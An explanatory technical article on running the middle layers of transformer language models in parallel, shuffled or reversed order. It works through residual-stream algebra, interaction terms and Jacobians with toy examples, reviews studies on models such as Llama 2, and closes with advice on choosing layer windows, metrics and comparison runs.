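# Running the middle layers of a transformer in parallel or in a different order

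## What a transformer layer does and the ways to rearrange layers

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, processes text with a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. The layers share one design, but each has its own learned weights. They run one after another, so layer 6 starts only when layer 5 has finished. In many trained models, researchers can shuffle the middle layers, reverse them, or run them side by side on the same input, and the model still works, though usually worse. They test this because running layers side by side might let several processors produce each word sooner, and because how much worse the model gets is evidence about how the layers divide the work.

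Most of these tests use a *frozen* model, a trained model used without further adjustment to its weights. They also tend to change only the *middle layers*, those left after setting aside the first few and the last one or two. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformer Layers as Painters* that Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023, failed badly when they skipped one of its earliest layers but still worked fairly well when they skipped a middle layer. The *window* is the consecutive run of layers that an experiment changes.

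### From text to prediction

A language model first splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its *embedding*. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The model keeps one running vector for each token position, starting with the embedding, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the *residual stream* and describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

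A *layer* here is one transformer block, which has two sublayers, attention and a feed-forward network (MLP). For each position, attention computes a set of weights over that position and the ones before it, multiplies the vectors there by learned matrices, takes their weighted sum, and adds the result to the stream. This is how information moves from one token to another. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP runs after attention and its input includes what attention added, so the order of the two sublayers matters.

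Modern transformers also normalise the input to each sublayer, whereas early ones normalised after each sublayer, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 uses a variant that leaves out the subtraction. The model normalises only the copy that the sublayer reads and leaves the stream itself unscaled. This makes it easier to move layers around, because a sublayer receives inputs of roughly the same size wherever it sits in the stack. The model doesn't normalise the sublayer's output in the same way, so an update of a given length changes the direction of a short stream vector more than that of a long one.

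Write A for attention and F for the feed-forward sublayer, each with its normalisation folded in. A layer that reads x adds

f(x) = A(x) + F(x + A(x))

and passes on x + f(x). The quantity f(x) is the layer's *update*. If x₀ is the embedding and xₖ is the stream after layer k, then a model with L layers ends with

x_L = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + f_L(x_{L−1}).

The final stream is the sum of the embedding and all the updates. Recent interpretability work still starts from this formula. For example, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed? (2026)* states it as a general property of models that normalise before each sublayer.

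The formula makes it plausible that layers could trade places, because a sum is the same in any order. The inputs in the brackets, however, do depend on order. Layer 2 reads x₁, which already contains layer 1's update. If layer 2 ran first, it would read x₀ and produce a somewhat different update. Some components may depend on order very strongly. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads clear space in the stream by reading what an earlier layer wrote and writing its negative. Such a component would have nothing to remove if it ran before that layer.

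Some of the largest open models of 2026 no longer fit the simple formula. The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps several copies of the stream. Each layer reads a weighted mix of the copies, writes its update back with another set of weights, and remixes the copies with a small matrix. Kimi (2026) built its 2.8-trillion-parameter model K3 on the method from *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which each sublayer reads a learned mixture of the embedding and earlier outputs, whereas an ordinary stream supplies a fixed sum (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). Anyone who reorders layers in models like these must also decide what happens to the mixing weights, so results from plain residual models may not carry over.

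### Rearranging a window of four layers

A toy example is enough to keep the various operations apart. Suppose that the stream is a single number instead of a vector, that it enters the window at 10, and that the window has four layers:

- Layer 1 adds 1.
- Layer 2 adds 10% of whatever it reads.
- Layer 3 adds 3.
- Layer 4 adds 20% of whatever it reads.

In the normal order, the stream goes from 10 to 11, 12.1, 15.1 and finally 18.12. The numbers are invented, and no real layer is this simple. The table shows the same four layers under each rearrangement. Its last column gives the *effective depth*, the number of steps that must still run one after another.

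| Rearrangement | How the layers run | Result | Effective depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 18.12 | 4 |
| Skipping | 1, 4 (layers 2 and 3 do not run) | 13.20 | 2 |
| Shuffling | a random order, here 2, 4, 1, 3 | 17.20 | 4 |
| Reversal | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 17.50 | 4 |
| Averaged parallel | all four read 10, and the mean of their outputs goes on | 11.75 | 1 |
| Summed parallel | all four read 10, and the stream receives every update in full | 17.00 | 1 |
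| Pairing | 1 and 2 both read 10, then 3 and 4 both read the resulting 12 | 17.40 | 2 |
| Looped parallel | averaged parallel, with its output fed back in, four passes in all | 17.83 | 4 |
| Single-layer repeat | layer 2 runs four times | 14.64 | 4 |
| Weight merging | one layer with the mean weights of 2 and 3 replaces both | 15.66 | 3 |

The two parallel rows with depth 1 are different operations. In averaged parallel, each layer's output is x plus its own update, so the mean of the four outputs is x plus a quarter of the combined updates. Summed parallel adds the combined updates in full. In this example, the four updates computed at 10 sum to 7, so averaging adds 1.75 and summing adds 7. With a window of ten layers, averaging would add a tenth of the combined updates. Sun and colleagues averaged. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues, 2025) gives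 a formula that keeps every update in full. Both teams describe their method as running layers in parallel, so a reader who compares their numbers has to check which operation produced them.

Summing the updates of layers run in parallel changes the result. For two layers, the normal result is x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)), and the summed result is x + f₁(x) + f₂(x). The difference, f₂(x + f₁(x)) − f₂(x), is the *interaction term*, the change in the second layer's update caused by the first layer's update. For layers 1 and 2 of the toy it is 0.1, because layer 2 would have added 10% of the 1 that layer 1 contributed. Summed parallel drops every interaction term in the window, while pairing drops only those between paired layers. In Calvo González and colleagues' example of pairing in layers 15 to 19, layers 15 and 16 run together, then 17 and 18 run together on the joint result, and 19 runs alone.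 They expected local order to matter less than global order, in which case pairing would disrupt the model less than running the whole window in parallel.

Looped parallel partly fixes the problems with averaging. Each pass adds the mean of the layers' updates, so running as many passes as there are layers adds up to roughly the full sum. From the second pass on, each layer's input also includes the other layers' earlier updates. Sun and colleagues tried this because they thought some layers might contribute only once the stream contains something for them to work on. Looping with as many passes as layers is no faster than the original model, since four passes over four layers take sixteen layer runs in four consecutive steps.

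Reversal is an extreme way to reorder layers because it flips the order of every pair in the window, whereas a random shuffle usually leaves some pairs in their original order.

Single-layer repeat, which Sun and colleagues did with the centre layer of the stack, is a much harsher test than shuffling, although both keep the number of layer runs in the window the same. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, distinguishes two operations on a pair of layers. In an *interchange*, the two layers trade places and both still run. In a *replacement*, a copy of one layer goes into the other's slot, so one layer runs twice and the other doesn't run. Interchanging layers 2 and 3 of the toy gives 18.48, close to the original 18.12, while putting a copy of layer 2 in layer 3's slot gives 15.97. Shuffling is a series of interchanges, and single-layer repeat is replacement across the whole window. Garcia complains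 that researchers often call two layers "equivalent" without specifying which of these tests they mean.

Weight merging averages the layers' learned matrices before the model runs. In the toy example, merging all four layers into one would give exactly 11.75, the same as averaged parallel. The results match only because each toy update is proportional to the layer's weights. A real layer multiplies several matrices together with nonlinear steps in between, so averaging two layers' weights can produce a layer that behaves like neither of them.

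### Where the idea came from

Adding each layer's output to its input became common in image recognition with the residual networks of 2015. Each block in such a network corresponds to a transformer layer and outputs its input plus a learned update. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and then altered it without retraining. Deleting any single block made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image, where the effect was modest. In VGG, an older design in which each layer replaces its input, deleting any one layer reduced the network to guessing. When they swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks in the residual network, its error rose smoothly as the order moved further from the original.

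Veit and colleagues base their explanation on the formula above. In a network of three blocks, the signal can go through or around each block, which makes eight paths from input to output. With 54 blocks there are 2⁵⁴ paths, and more than 95% of them pass through between 19 and 35 blocks. Deleting one block removes half of the paths. Deleting ten leaves about a thousandth of them, or 2⁴⁴, and with ten blocks deleted the error stayed around 0.2. They concluded that a residual network behaves like an ensemble of many shallower networks, whose performance declines gradually as members are removed. However, the paths are not independent networks, because a nonlinear block acts on the sum of everything that reaches it and does not process each path separately. Veit and colleagues stop short of calling the network a strict ensemble.

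Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, thought this left open the main question of how a block can handle inputs it never received in training. They proposed that the first block of a group makes a rough estimate of some set of features, and the following blocks refine that estimate instead of each building a new representation. A block that runs earlier or later than usual would then still receive the kind of input it can use.

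Unlike the ensemble reading, this reading predicts that the gap between an intermediate value and the final value within a group should average zero. Greff and colleagues checked this with 5,000 images on a 50-layer network with four groups of blocks. In the first three groups, the average gap was close to zero and its spread shrank from block to block, as this reading predicts. The last group, which had only three blocks, fitted less well, and its estimates were too low on average. The zero average is also a fairly weak test, since blocks that added unrelated information with no overall bias would pass it too, so the shrinking spread is better evidence.

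Image networks are divided into groups of blocks at the points where the size of the representation changes, and Veit and colleagues could swap only blocks of matching size. A transformer has no such boundaries. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024), which applies the refinement interpretation to language models, points out that the residual stream keeps the same coordinates from the first layer to the last. Any layer can therefore run in any position, and only a test can show whether the layers form groups that the architecture doesn't reveal.

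How much of its performance does a language model keep when its middle layers run in parallel or in an order not used in training? If it keeps most of its performance, does the rearrangement make the model faster, reveal something about how the middle layers represent information, or neither?

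## Estimating what a new order will cost: why small updates nearly commute

Before rearranging a model's layers, a researcher can estimate roughly how much the result will change from each layer's update and the rate at which that update responds to a change in the layer's input. To a first approximation, a new order doesn't change the sum of the updates. It changes only the interaction terms, which are the effects of one layer's update on another's, and these are small when the updates are small. This is why a trained model can still work after its layers are rearranged.

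### Two layers

Take two consecutive layers with updates f and g, whose interaction term is g(x + f(x)) − g(x). If f(x) is small, then

g(x + f(x)) ≈ g(x) + J_g f(x).

J_g is the *Jacobian* of g at x, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in g's output changes as the j-th number in its input changes, so the product J_g f(x) approximates the interaction term. Because attention reads several token positions, x must include the streams at all positions.

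Writing f and g for the two updates at x, the results are:

- Normal order: x + f + g + J_g f
- Swapped order: x + f + g + J_f g
- Summed parallel: x + f + g

The normal and swapped results differ by approximately J_g f − J_f g. Running the two layers in parallel and summing their updates omits the J_g f term. If every update were half as large, the Jacobians would halve too, so both errors would fall to about a quarter. The terms this approximation leaves out would shrink even faster.

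Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, derive the same expressions for the attention and feed-forward sublayers inside a single layer. They point out that how much swapping changes the output doesn't determine how much running in parallel changes it. For example, one of the toy layers from earlier adds 10% of what it reads and another adds 20%. Starting from 10, they reach 13.2 in either order, but summed parallel gives 13. Summed parallel can also match the original order when swapping doesn't. If the 10% layer runs first and a layer that always adds 1 runs second, the result is 12, and summed parallel also gives 12, but swapping them gives 12.1.

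Calvo González and colleagues tried running layers in parallel because shuffling them had done little damage. That was a reasonable guess, and it worked on Llama 2 7B, but tolerance to shuffling doesn't guarantee tolerance to parallel running. A model that tolerates shuffling may have layers whose interaction terms are large but nearly equal in either order, and running those layers in parallel would drop the terms.

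### A worked example

Suppose the stream holds two numbers, x = (1, 1). Layer f adds *a* times the second number to the first, and layer g adds *a* times the first number to the second. The interaction terms are J_g f = (0, a²) and J_f g = (a², 0). The estimate is exact here because both layers are linear. The table gives the results for a small and a large value of *a*. The error is the straight-line distance from the normal result.

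| Operation | Result, a = 0.1 | Error | Result, a = 0.5 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f, then g | (1.1, 1.11) | 0 | (1.5, 1.75) | 0 |
| g, then f | (1.11, 1.1) | 0.014 | (1.75, 1.5) | 0.354 |
| Summed parallel | (1.1, 1.1) | 0.010 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.250 |
| Averaged parallel | (1.05, 1.05) | 0.078 | (1.25, 1.25) | 0.559 |

Making the updates five times as large makes the errors from swapping and summing 25 times as large. Averaging has a larger error than summing because it drops half of each update as well as the interaction term, but its error grows only about sevenfold. The averaging error is nearly eight times the summing error when updates are small, and only about twice the summing error when they are large.

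### A window of many layers

For a window of M layers, with every update and Jacobian taken at the window's input x, the normal result is approximately

x + (sum of all updates) + (sum of J_j f_i over every pair in which layer i runs before layer j).

Each pair of layers has one interaction term, so a window of M layers has M(M−1)/2 terms, or 45 for ten layers. Running all ten layers in parallel and summing their updates drops all 45 terms, while running them in parallel pairs drops only the five within the pairs. Reversing the order replaces every J_j f_i with J_i f_j, and a random order does this for half of the pairs on average. Running all the layers in parallel and averaging their updates drops every interaction term and also a share 1 − 1/M of the summed updates. For small updates, losing that share matters more than losing the interaction terms, because it is proportional to the size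 of the updates and the interaction terms are proportional to the square of that size.

This count is inferred from the algebra, not measured. It treats all the terms as equally important, and they may partly cancel. If they all had the same size and pointed in unrelated directions, their squared lengths would add. A shuffle would then have the same expected squared error as summed parallel, because it changes half as many pairs but each changed pair loses one term and gains another. Reversal would have twice the squared error of summed parallel.

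Results from Calvo González and colleagues on Llama 2 7B allow a rough check of the assumption that the terms are unrelated. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error per token, where lower is better. Shuffling ten layers starting at layer 15 raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1, and running ten layers starting at layer 17 as one parallel block raised it to 9.3. The similar increases fit the assumption, although the windows differ slightly.

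The count of lost interaction terms fits the results for pairing less well. Running layers 4 to 29 in pairs lost only 13 terms but raised perplexity to 9.1. That is about the same increase as the parallel block caused, over more than twice as many layers, so the count is right that pairing does less damage per layer. But each lost term raised perplexity about three times as much as in the parallel block. One likely reason is that the window included early layers, which are more sensitive. Another is that neighbouring layers may interact more strongly than distant ones, in which case pairing drops the most important terms. Calvo González and colleagues also ran layers in threes, which did worse than pairs. This matches the count, since threes lose one term per layer and pairs lose half a term.

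Measuring the interaction terms is better than counting them, and Mudarisov and colleagues did this for the two sublayers within a layer. They scored each layer by how much the feed-forward update changes when it reads the stream from before attention instead of after it, divided by the size of the update. They then ran the feed-forward sublayer in parallel with attention in some layers and measured the increase in loss, the average prediction error per token. In GPT-2-large, doing this in the 18 lowest-scoring layers increased the loss by 0.02, a 2% rise in perplexity. Doing it in the four highest-scoring layers increased the loss by 0.29, which raises perplexity by about a third. The gap was wider in Mistral 7B, where the loss rose by 0.009 for eight low-scoring layers and by 0.71, which doubles perplexity, for four high-scoring ones. So, at least for sublayers, the size of the interaction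 term is a good guide to which ones can share an input. The same score is easy to compute for two whole layers.

### What the skip connection contributes

This argument depends on the *skip connection*, which adds a layer's input to its output. Without it, the normal order gives g(f(x)) and the swapped order gives f(g(x)). These share no dominant x + f + g term, so they can differ completely even if both layers make mild changes.

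In *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021), Zhao, Pascual and colleagues found that swapping neighbouring layers of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, lowered accuracy by only about 2% on average. They wanted to know which component was responsible, but BERT failed to train without parts such as the skip connections. So they trained small convolutional networks, a design for images, to recognise handwritten digits, and compared a plain network, one with layer normalisation and one with a skip connection around every layer. The unmodified baseline reached 99.1% accuracy. Swapping two neighbouring layers reduced the plain network to random guessing, and layer normalisation didn't help. The network with skip connections lost almost no accuracy, and it also stayed much more accurate than the others when they shuffled more than two layers.

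This comparison is clean, and it agrees with what Veit and colleagues saw when they deleted layers from VGG and from a residual network. But it is small, and handwritten digits are an easy task. A network may need so little of its depth for them that almost any order works once the signal can get through. The experiment shows that skip connections can make layers commute, but not how much of BERT's tolerance comes from them.

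Skip connections also seem to affect what the layers learn. *Residual Alignment* (2024) examined the Jacobians of the updates in trained image networks and found that the strongest input and output directions of different layers line up. A layer's update magnified a small change in its input by at most a factor of roughly one divided by the layer's depth. Without skip connections, the alignment disappeared.

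### Why updates are small next to the stream

The later layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, so the size of an update matters only relative to the size of the stream. If the stream is eight times as long as the earlier layer's update, the update changes that copy by at most about an eighth of the copy's length.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, explain why this ratio tends to fall with depth. Every layer adds to the stream, so the stream gets longer, but in an untrained model the sublayers' outputs don't, because normalisation rescales their inputs to a similar size. If the updates all had length 1 and pointed in unrelated directions, the stream would be about 3 long after nine layers and 8 long after 64. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but most developers use weight decay, which discourages this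 by pulling weights towards zero.

Their measurements on Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, mostly agree. The stream grew rapidly and the sublayer outputs grew more slowly. But the ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. These figures come from ten school maths problems, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any exact value.

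Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) formalize this argument in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. Assuming that the inputs and weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, they prove that the variance of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If the growth is exponential, deep layers approach the identity, passing on their input nearly unchanged. The assumption describes an untrained model better than a trained one, but their plots of the Jacobians in trained Llama 2 7B also show the diagonal becoming more dominant with depth.

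To test the role of normalisation, they trained two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalised. With normalisation before each sublayer, the deep layers resembled one another, and removing most layers after the first had little effect on performance. With normalisation after each sublayer, the early layers resembled one another instead, and the deep layers mattered. This complicates the explanation of Zhao and colleagues' results. BERT normalises after each sublayer, so a stream that keeps outgrowing its updates can't be why BERT's layers commute.

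Accumulation is probably not the whole cause in newer models either. If it were, countering it should make the later layers do more. Sun, Song and colleagues proposed countering it by dividing the normalised input of layer ℓ by √ℓ, and report better training at sizes from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied the same scaling and found no improvement in the use of later layers on any of three diagnostics. Depth itself seems to matter. In a controlled comparison, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that deeper models of the same width had more interchangeable layers, although they also had more parameters.

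Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CQIL*, tested more directly what happens when a layer misses recent updates. In LLaMA 7B, Meta's model from 2023, they gave one layer at a time the input of an earlier layer, so that only this layer missed the updates made since that point. For most middle layers, using the input of the layer just before changed perplexity little, but the first and last layers were sensitive. Zou and colleagues attribute the early layers' sensitivity partly to errors that spread through all the layers above, and the last layers' sensitivity to their direct effect on the output. The first-order estimate ignores both effects because it describes the stream at the end of the window, not the model's prediction.

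### How strongly layers respond to each other

Small updates would not be enough to make layers nearly commute if the Jacobians were very large. Garcia measured the Jacobians in two older 24-layer models, GPT-2-Medium and Pythia-410M, using ten prompts to estimate the largest factor by which each layer's update can magnify a small change in its input. A factor below 1 means the update always changes by less than the input did.

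| Layer (counting from 0) | GPT-2-Medium | Pythia-410M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17.7 | 15.0 |
| 6 | 1.45 | 1.52 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 18 | 0.76 | 5.39 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 4.51 |
| 23 | 2.18 | 12.3 |

Garcia reasoned that swapping layers would do little damage if the factor stayed below 1. That condition mostly failed, since only layer 20 in GPT-2-Medium and no layer in Pythia-410M met it on every prompt. Yet in the pretrained models that Garcia tested, swapping two layers never did more damage than replacing one with a copy of the other.

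Part of the answer is that a copy causes a first-order error, f − g, because one update disappears and another appears twice. A swap leaves only J_g f − J_f g. Garcia gives three ways in which this difference can be small:

- The Jacobians may be small, as in the later middle layers of GPT-2-Medium.
- The two layers may do nearly the same thing, so that f ≈ g and J_f ≈ J_g and the two terms cancel.
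- The layers may differ while J_g f and J_f g still happen to be close, which Garcia suggests for models like Pythia.

The last of these describes two layers that commute without explaining why they do. The cancellation between similar layers is well motivated, but it helps only with reordering. Running the layers in parallel and summing their updates drops the entire J_g f term, however similar the layers are. Near-duplicate layers are therefore safe to swap but not necessarily safe to run in parallel.

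Swapping layers did not always harm the model less than copying them in Garcia's own training runs, which included two models of 152 million parameters trained from scratch. At the median, swapping neighbours harmed one model about a third as much as copying did, and the other about half as much. For layers three apart, swapping did more harm than copying in both models. The number of pairs whose order changes may explain this. Swapping two layers that are d positions apart inverts 2d − 1 pairs, because each of the two also changes sides with every layer in between. That is one pair for neighbours and five for layers three apart.

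The factors in the table are also worst cases, because each one is for the direction to which its layer is most sensitive. The interaction term depends on whether the earlier layer writes in that direction. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. They found that the directions in which each layer's output responds most overlap with the next layer's most sensitive directions about as much as random directions would. This suggests that real interaction terms are much smaller than the worst case, although they measured how layers pass on small changes, not the updates themselves. The overlap was also low in untrained OLMo, so the low overlap probably comes from the architecture and the thousands of dimensions in the stream.

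The same measurements show that late layers are not close to the identity. Fernando and Guitchounts divided the size of the update's Jacobian by the size of the whole layer's Jacobian, including the skip connection. In Llama 3.1 8B, this ratio fell with depth from 0.963 to 0.518. A late layer responds less to its input than an early one, but its update still accounts for a large part of the response.

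There is also evidence that layers are similar in the way that makes terms cancel. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, compared the Jacobians of different layers' updates in more than 30 language models. In trained models, different layers tended to share the directions they were most sensitive to and the directions they wrote in most strongly. Untrained models showed no such pattern, and over training it became strongest between neighbours. Swapping neighbours should therefore disrupt the model least, though this is little evidence about whether they can run in parallel.

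### When a small update matters a great deal

A later layer can depend on exactly what an earlier one wrote, even if that adds little to the length of the stream. The standard example is the *induction head*, which Elhage and colleagues described in small attention-only models. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later contains "Marie" again. At "Curie", an attention head in an early layer writes into the stream that the previous token was "Marie". At the second "Marie", a head in a later layer looks for positions with this mark, finds "Curie" and raises its probability as the next token. If the two layers run side by side or in reverse order, the head looking for the mark doesn't find it, and the mechanism fails. The mark may be tiny, but the later head is very sensitive in that direction, so J_g f is large.

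A linear estimate also works poorly for attention here. Attention weights can jump from nearly zero to nearly one when a match appears, so the update can change much more than its rate of change at x implies.

Csordás and colleagues looked for such dependencies in Llama 3.1 70B. They subtracted one layer's update from the input of a later layer and measured how much the later layer's own update changed, which gives the exact interaction term. When they counted only effects on later tokens, most pairs of layers interacted weakly and a few interacted strongly. The strongly interacting layers were not always close together. In a separate test, they skipped one layer entirely and let the effects carry through the later layers. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed later updates much less than skipping one in the first half, although the second-half layers were just as important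 for the final prediction. Summed parallel should do best under these conditions, because the updates matter for the prediction but have little effect on each other.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in many recent models a layer often partly undoes what the layer just before it wrote. A small-update argument misses this interaction. They measured the cosine similarity between layers' updates, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Across about 100,000 tokens, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Updates from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or mildly reinforcing. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, but not in GPT-2 or Phi.

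Patrawala and colleagues changed the first layer's update and found that the second layer adjusted its correction to match. This ruled out the possibility that the second layer writes an opposing update whatever the first one does, which would also produce a negative similarity but would cause no error when the layers run in parallel. In some directions, the second layer removed what the first had written one for one. The interaction term there is as large as the part of the update it cancels, so it is a first-order loss.

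The corrections come almost entirely from the next layer, which counts against pairing. Calvo González and colleagues chose pairing on the assumption that local order matters less than global order. Running layers 15 and 16 together removes layer 16's correction of layer 15, so what layer 15 wrote stays in the stream for layer 17 to read. Pairing keeps the corrections between pairs, such as layer 17's correction of layer 16, so it loses about half of them, while one large parallel block would lose them all. The corrections were most frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, and they increased by about one per token for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. A test on short passages of ordinary prose may therefore underestimate how much parallel layers hurt performance on calculations or long documents.

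## Setting up a test: which layers to change, what to compare with and what to measure

The small-update argument predicts roughly how far a new order moves the residual stream, but not how much worse the model will perform. To find that out, researchers have to run the model with its layers rearranged. The result depends on which layers they change, how they measure the drop in performance and what they compare the rearranged model with. These choices differ between the main studies.

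### Choosing the window

Sun and colleagues first looked for the fragile ends of Llama 2 7B by skipping each layer in turn and by swapping each layer with the next. They then placed a window at the centre of the stack and widened it by one layer on each side at a time. They did the same in BERT-Large, which has 24 layers. The paper gives the window's boundaries in slightly different ways, but its examples fit a window of T − 2N − 1 layers, where T is the number of layers in the model and N is the last layer before the window. For Llama 2 7B with N = 13, the window has five layers. Plotting one curve per operation against window width makes it easy to compare shuffling with reversal or skipping.

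A centred window can't separate the effect of width from the effect of position. Each widening adds an earlier layer and a later one, so a sudden drop in performance may mean that the window has become too wide, or only that it has reached a layer that tolerates no change. Calvo González and colleagues avoided this by trying every window of two or more consecutive layers in Llama 2 7B, 496 in all. They measured perplexity for each on a sample of RedPajama, an open collection of training text, and plotted the results as a heat map, with the window's first layer on one axis and its last on the other. They made separate maps for shuffling the layers, removing them, merging them, running them as one parallel block and running them in parallel pairs. The best windows were off-centre. Pairing did least harm when the window ended at layer 28 in Llama 2 7B, and at layer 25 in the 28-layer Llama 3.2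 3B.

With so many candidates, the best window will look better than it is if you choose and score it on the same text. For example, Garcia searched for layers to remove from Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model that Alibaba released in 2025. Removing five layers raised perplexity by 21% when the search and scoring used the same text, and by 30% when the search used separate text.

Zou and colleagues gave one layer at a time in LLaMA 7B the input of an earlier layer and measured perplexity on 500 held-out sequences of 2,048 tokens. When the earlier layer was the one just before, this was exactly the same as running the two layers in parallel and summing their updates. Their results therefore show which neighbouring layers could run in parallel, and these were mostly in the middle of the stack. The test doesn't show what happens when many layers miss updates at once, so it is better for choosing a window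 of layers than for predicting how much running the whole window in parallel would raise perplexity.

Papers number layers differently. Garcia counts layers from 0. Calvo González and colleagues describe layers 15 to 25 as ten layers, which counts only one of the two endpoints.

### Choosing the measure

Perplexity is the most common measure because it needs only ordinary text. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) gives the usual formula for a text of n tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to each actual token:

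perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × sum of ln p )

The natural logarithm of perplexity is the average prediction error per token, measured in *nats*. The difference in error between two models is the logarithm of the ratio of their perplexities. When Calvo González and colleagues shuffled ten middle layers of Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 6.2 to 9.1, so the error rose by ln(9.1/6.2), or about 0.38 nats per token.

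They describe this impact as surprisingly low. It is low compared with that of shuffling the first layers, but the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) still fell from 16% to 11%. Over a sentence of 20 tokens, the shuffled model gives the actual text a probability about 2,000 times lower than the original does. Shuffling ten layers of Llama 2 7B raised its perplexity by 47%, about as much as removing five of Qwen3-8B's layers did in one of Garcia's tests (45%). The models and texts differ, so this comparison is rough.

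Differences in raw perplexity points are harder to interpret, because the starting perplexity depends on the text and on how much context the model gets. Qwen3-8B had a perplexity of 12.1 in one of Garcia's set-ups and 23.5 in another, both on Wikipedia text. A rise of 2.9 points would be 0.22 nats from the first value and 0.12 nats from the second.

*KL divergence* compares the rearranged model's next-token probabilities with the original model's, instead of with the text. At each position it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the original model's probability and q is the rearranged model's. Suppose the original gives three tokens 70%, 20% and 10%, and the rearranged model gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The KL divergence is 0.027 nats, but a measure that only counted changes in the top token would record no difference, because both models rank the same token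 first. KL divergence also treats every change as damage, even one that improves the prediction.

Accuracy on benchmarks is closer to what users care about, but raw percentages can mislead. Sun and colleagues rescaled their Llama 2 scores so that 0 is the score from guessing and 1 is the score of the full model:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (full model's score − chance)

Subtracting the score expected from guessing can change the results a lot. When Calvo González and colleagues paired layers 10 to 28 of Llama 2 7B, its accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, fell from 45.8% to 35.2%. The model kept 77% of its accuracy but only 49% of its margin over guessing. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, the model kept 94% of its margin.

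Those two benchmarks are worth reporting separately because their results differ. Sun and colleagues summarised five Llama 2 benchmarks by their median, which would not change even if the two lowest scores fell to zero. Their maths benchmark, GSM8K, was among those that declined most steeply under most rearrangements, so the median curves understate the damage to maths performance.

Perplexity can hide failures too. When Garcia removed one layer of Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by only 2.5% and accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks fell by about 4% of its original value. But accuracy fell from 66% to 50% on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage. Each accuracy score used 500 questions, which is enough to make a 16-point drop clear, but smaller drops need more. Garcia estimates that the margin of error with 200 questions per task is 6 to 7 points, so a loss of one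 or two points can't be distinguished from noise.

The choice of text also matters. Garcia ranked pairs of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 Medium by how well one layer could replace the other. Twenty prompts gave nearly the same ranking as 500. But on a mixture that included code, dialogue and poetry, the most interchangeable pair was layers 4 and 5, while on Wikipedia prose alone it was layers 1 and 2.

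### Comparison runs

The most important comparison is with skipping the same layers, because it shows whether the rearranged layers still do anything useful. Averaged parallel especially needs this check because it adds only a fraction of the layers' combined updates, which is already close to skipping them. A model that still performs well with it may not need those layers much. Sun and colleagues included skipping in their comparison of all the operations, and Calvo González and colleagues removed the same stretches of layers that they shuffled and ran in parallel.

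A shuffling test needs several random orders, since some disturb the model much more than others. In a window of ten layers, a random order reverses about half of the 45 pairs of layers on average, but orders that reverse fewer than 17 or more than 28 are common. Sun and colleagues averaged ten random orders, and Calvo González and colleagues drew a new order each time they ran the model. In narrow windows, many draws change the order little or not at all. With three layers, for example, one order in six is the original. It is therefore useful to exclude the original order and to report the spread of results as well as the average.

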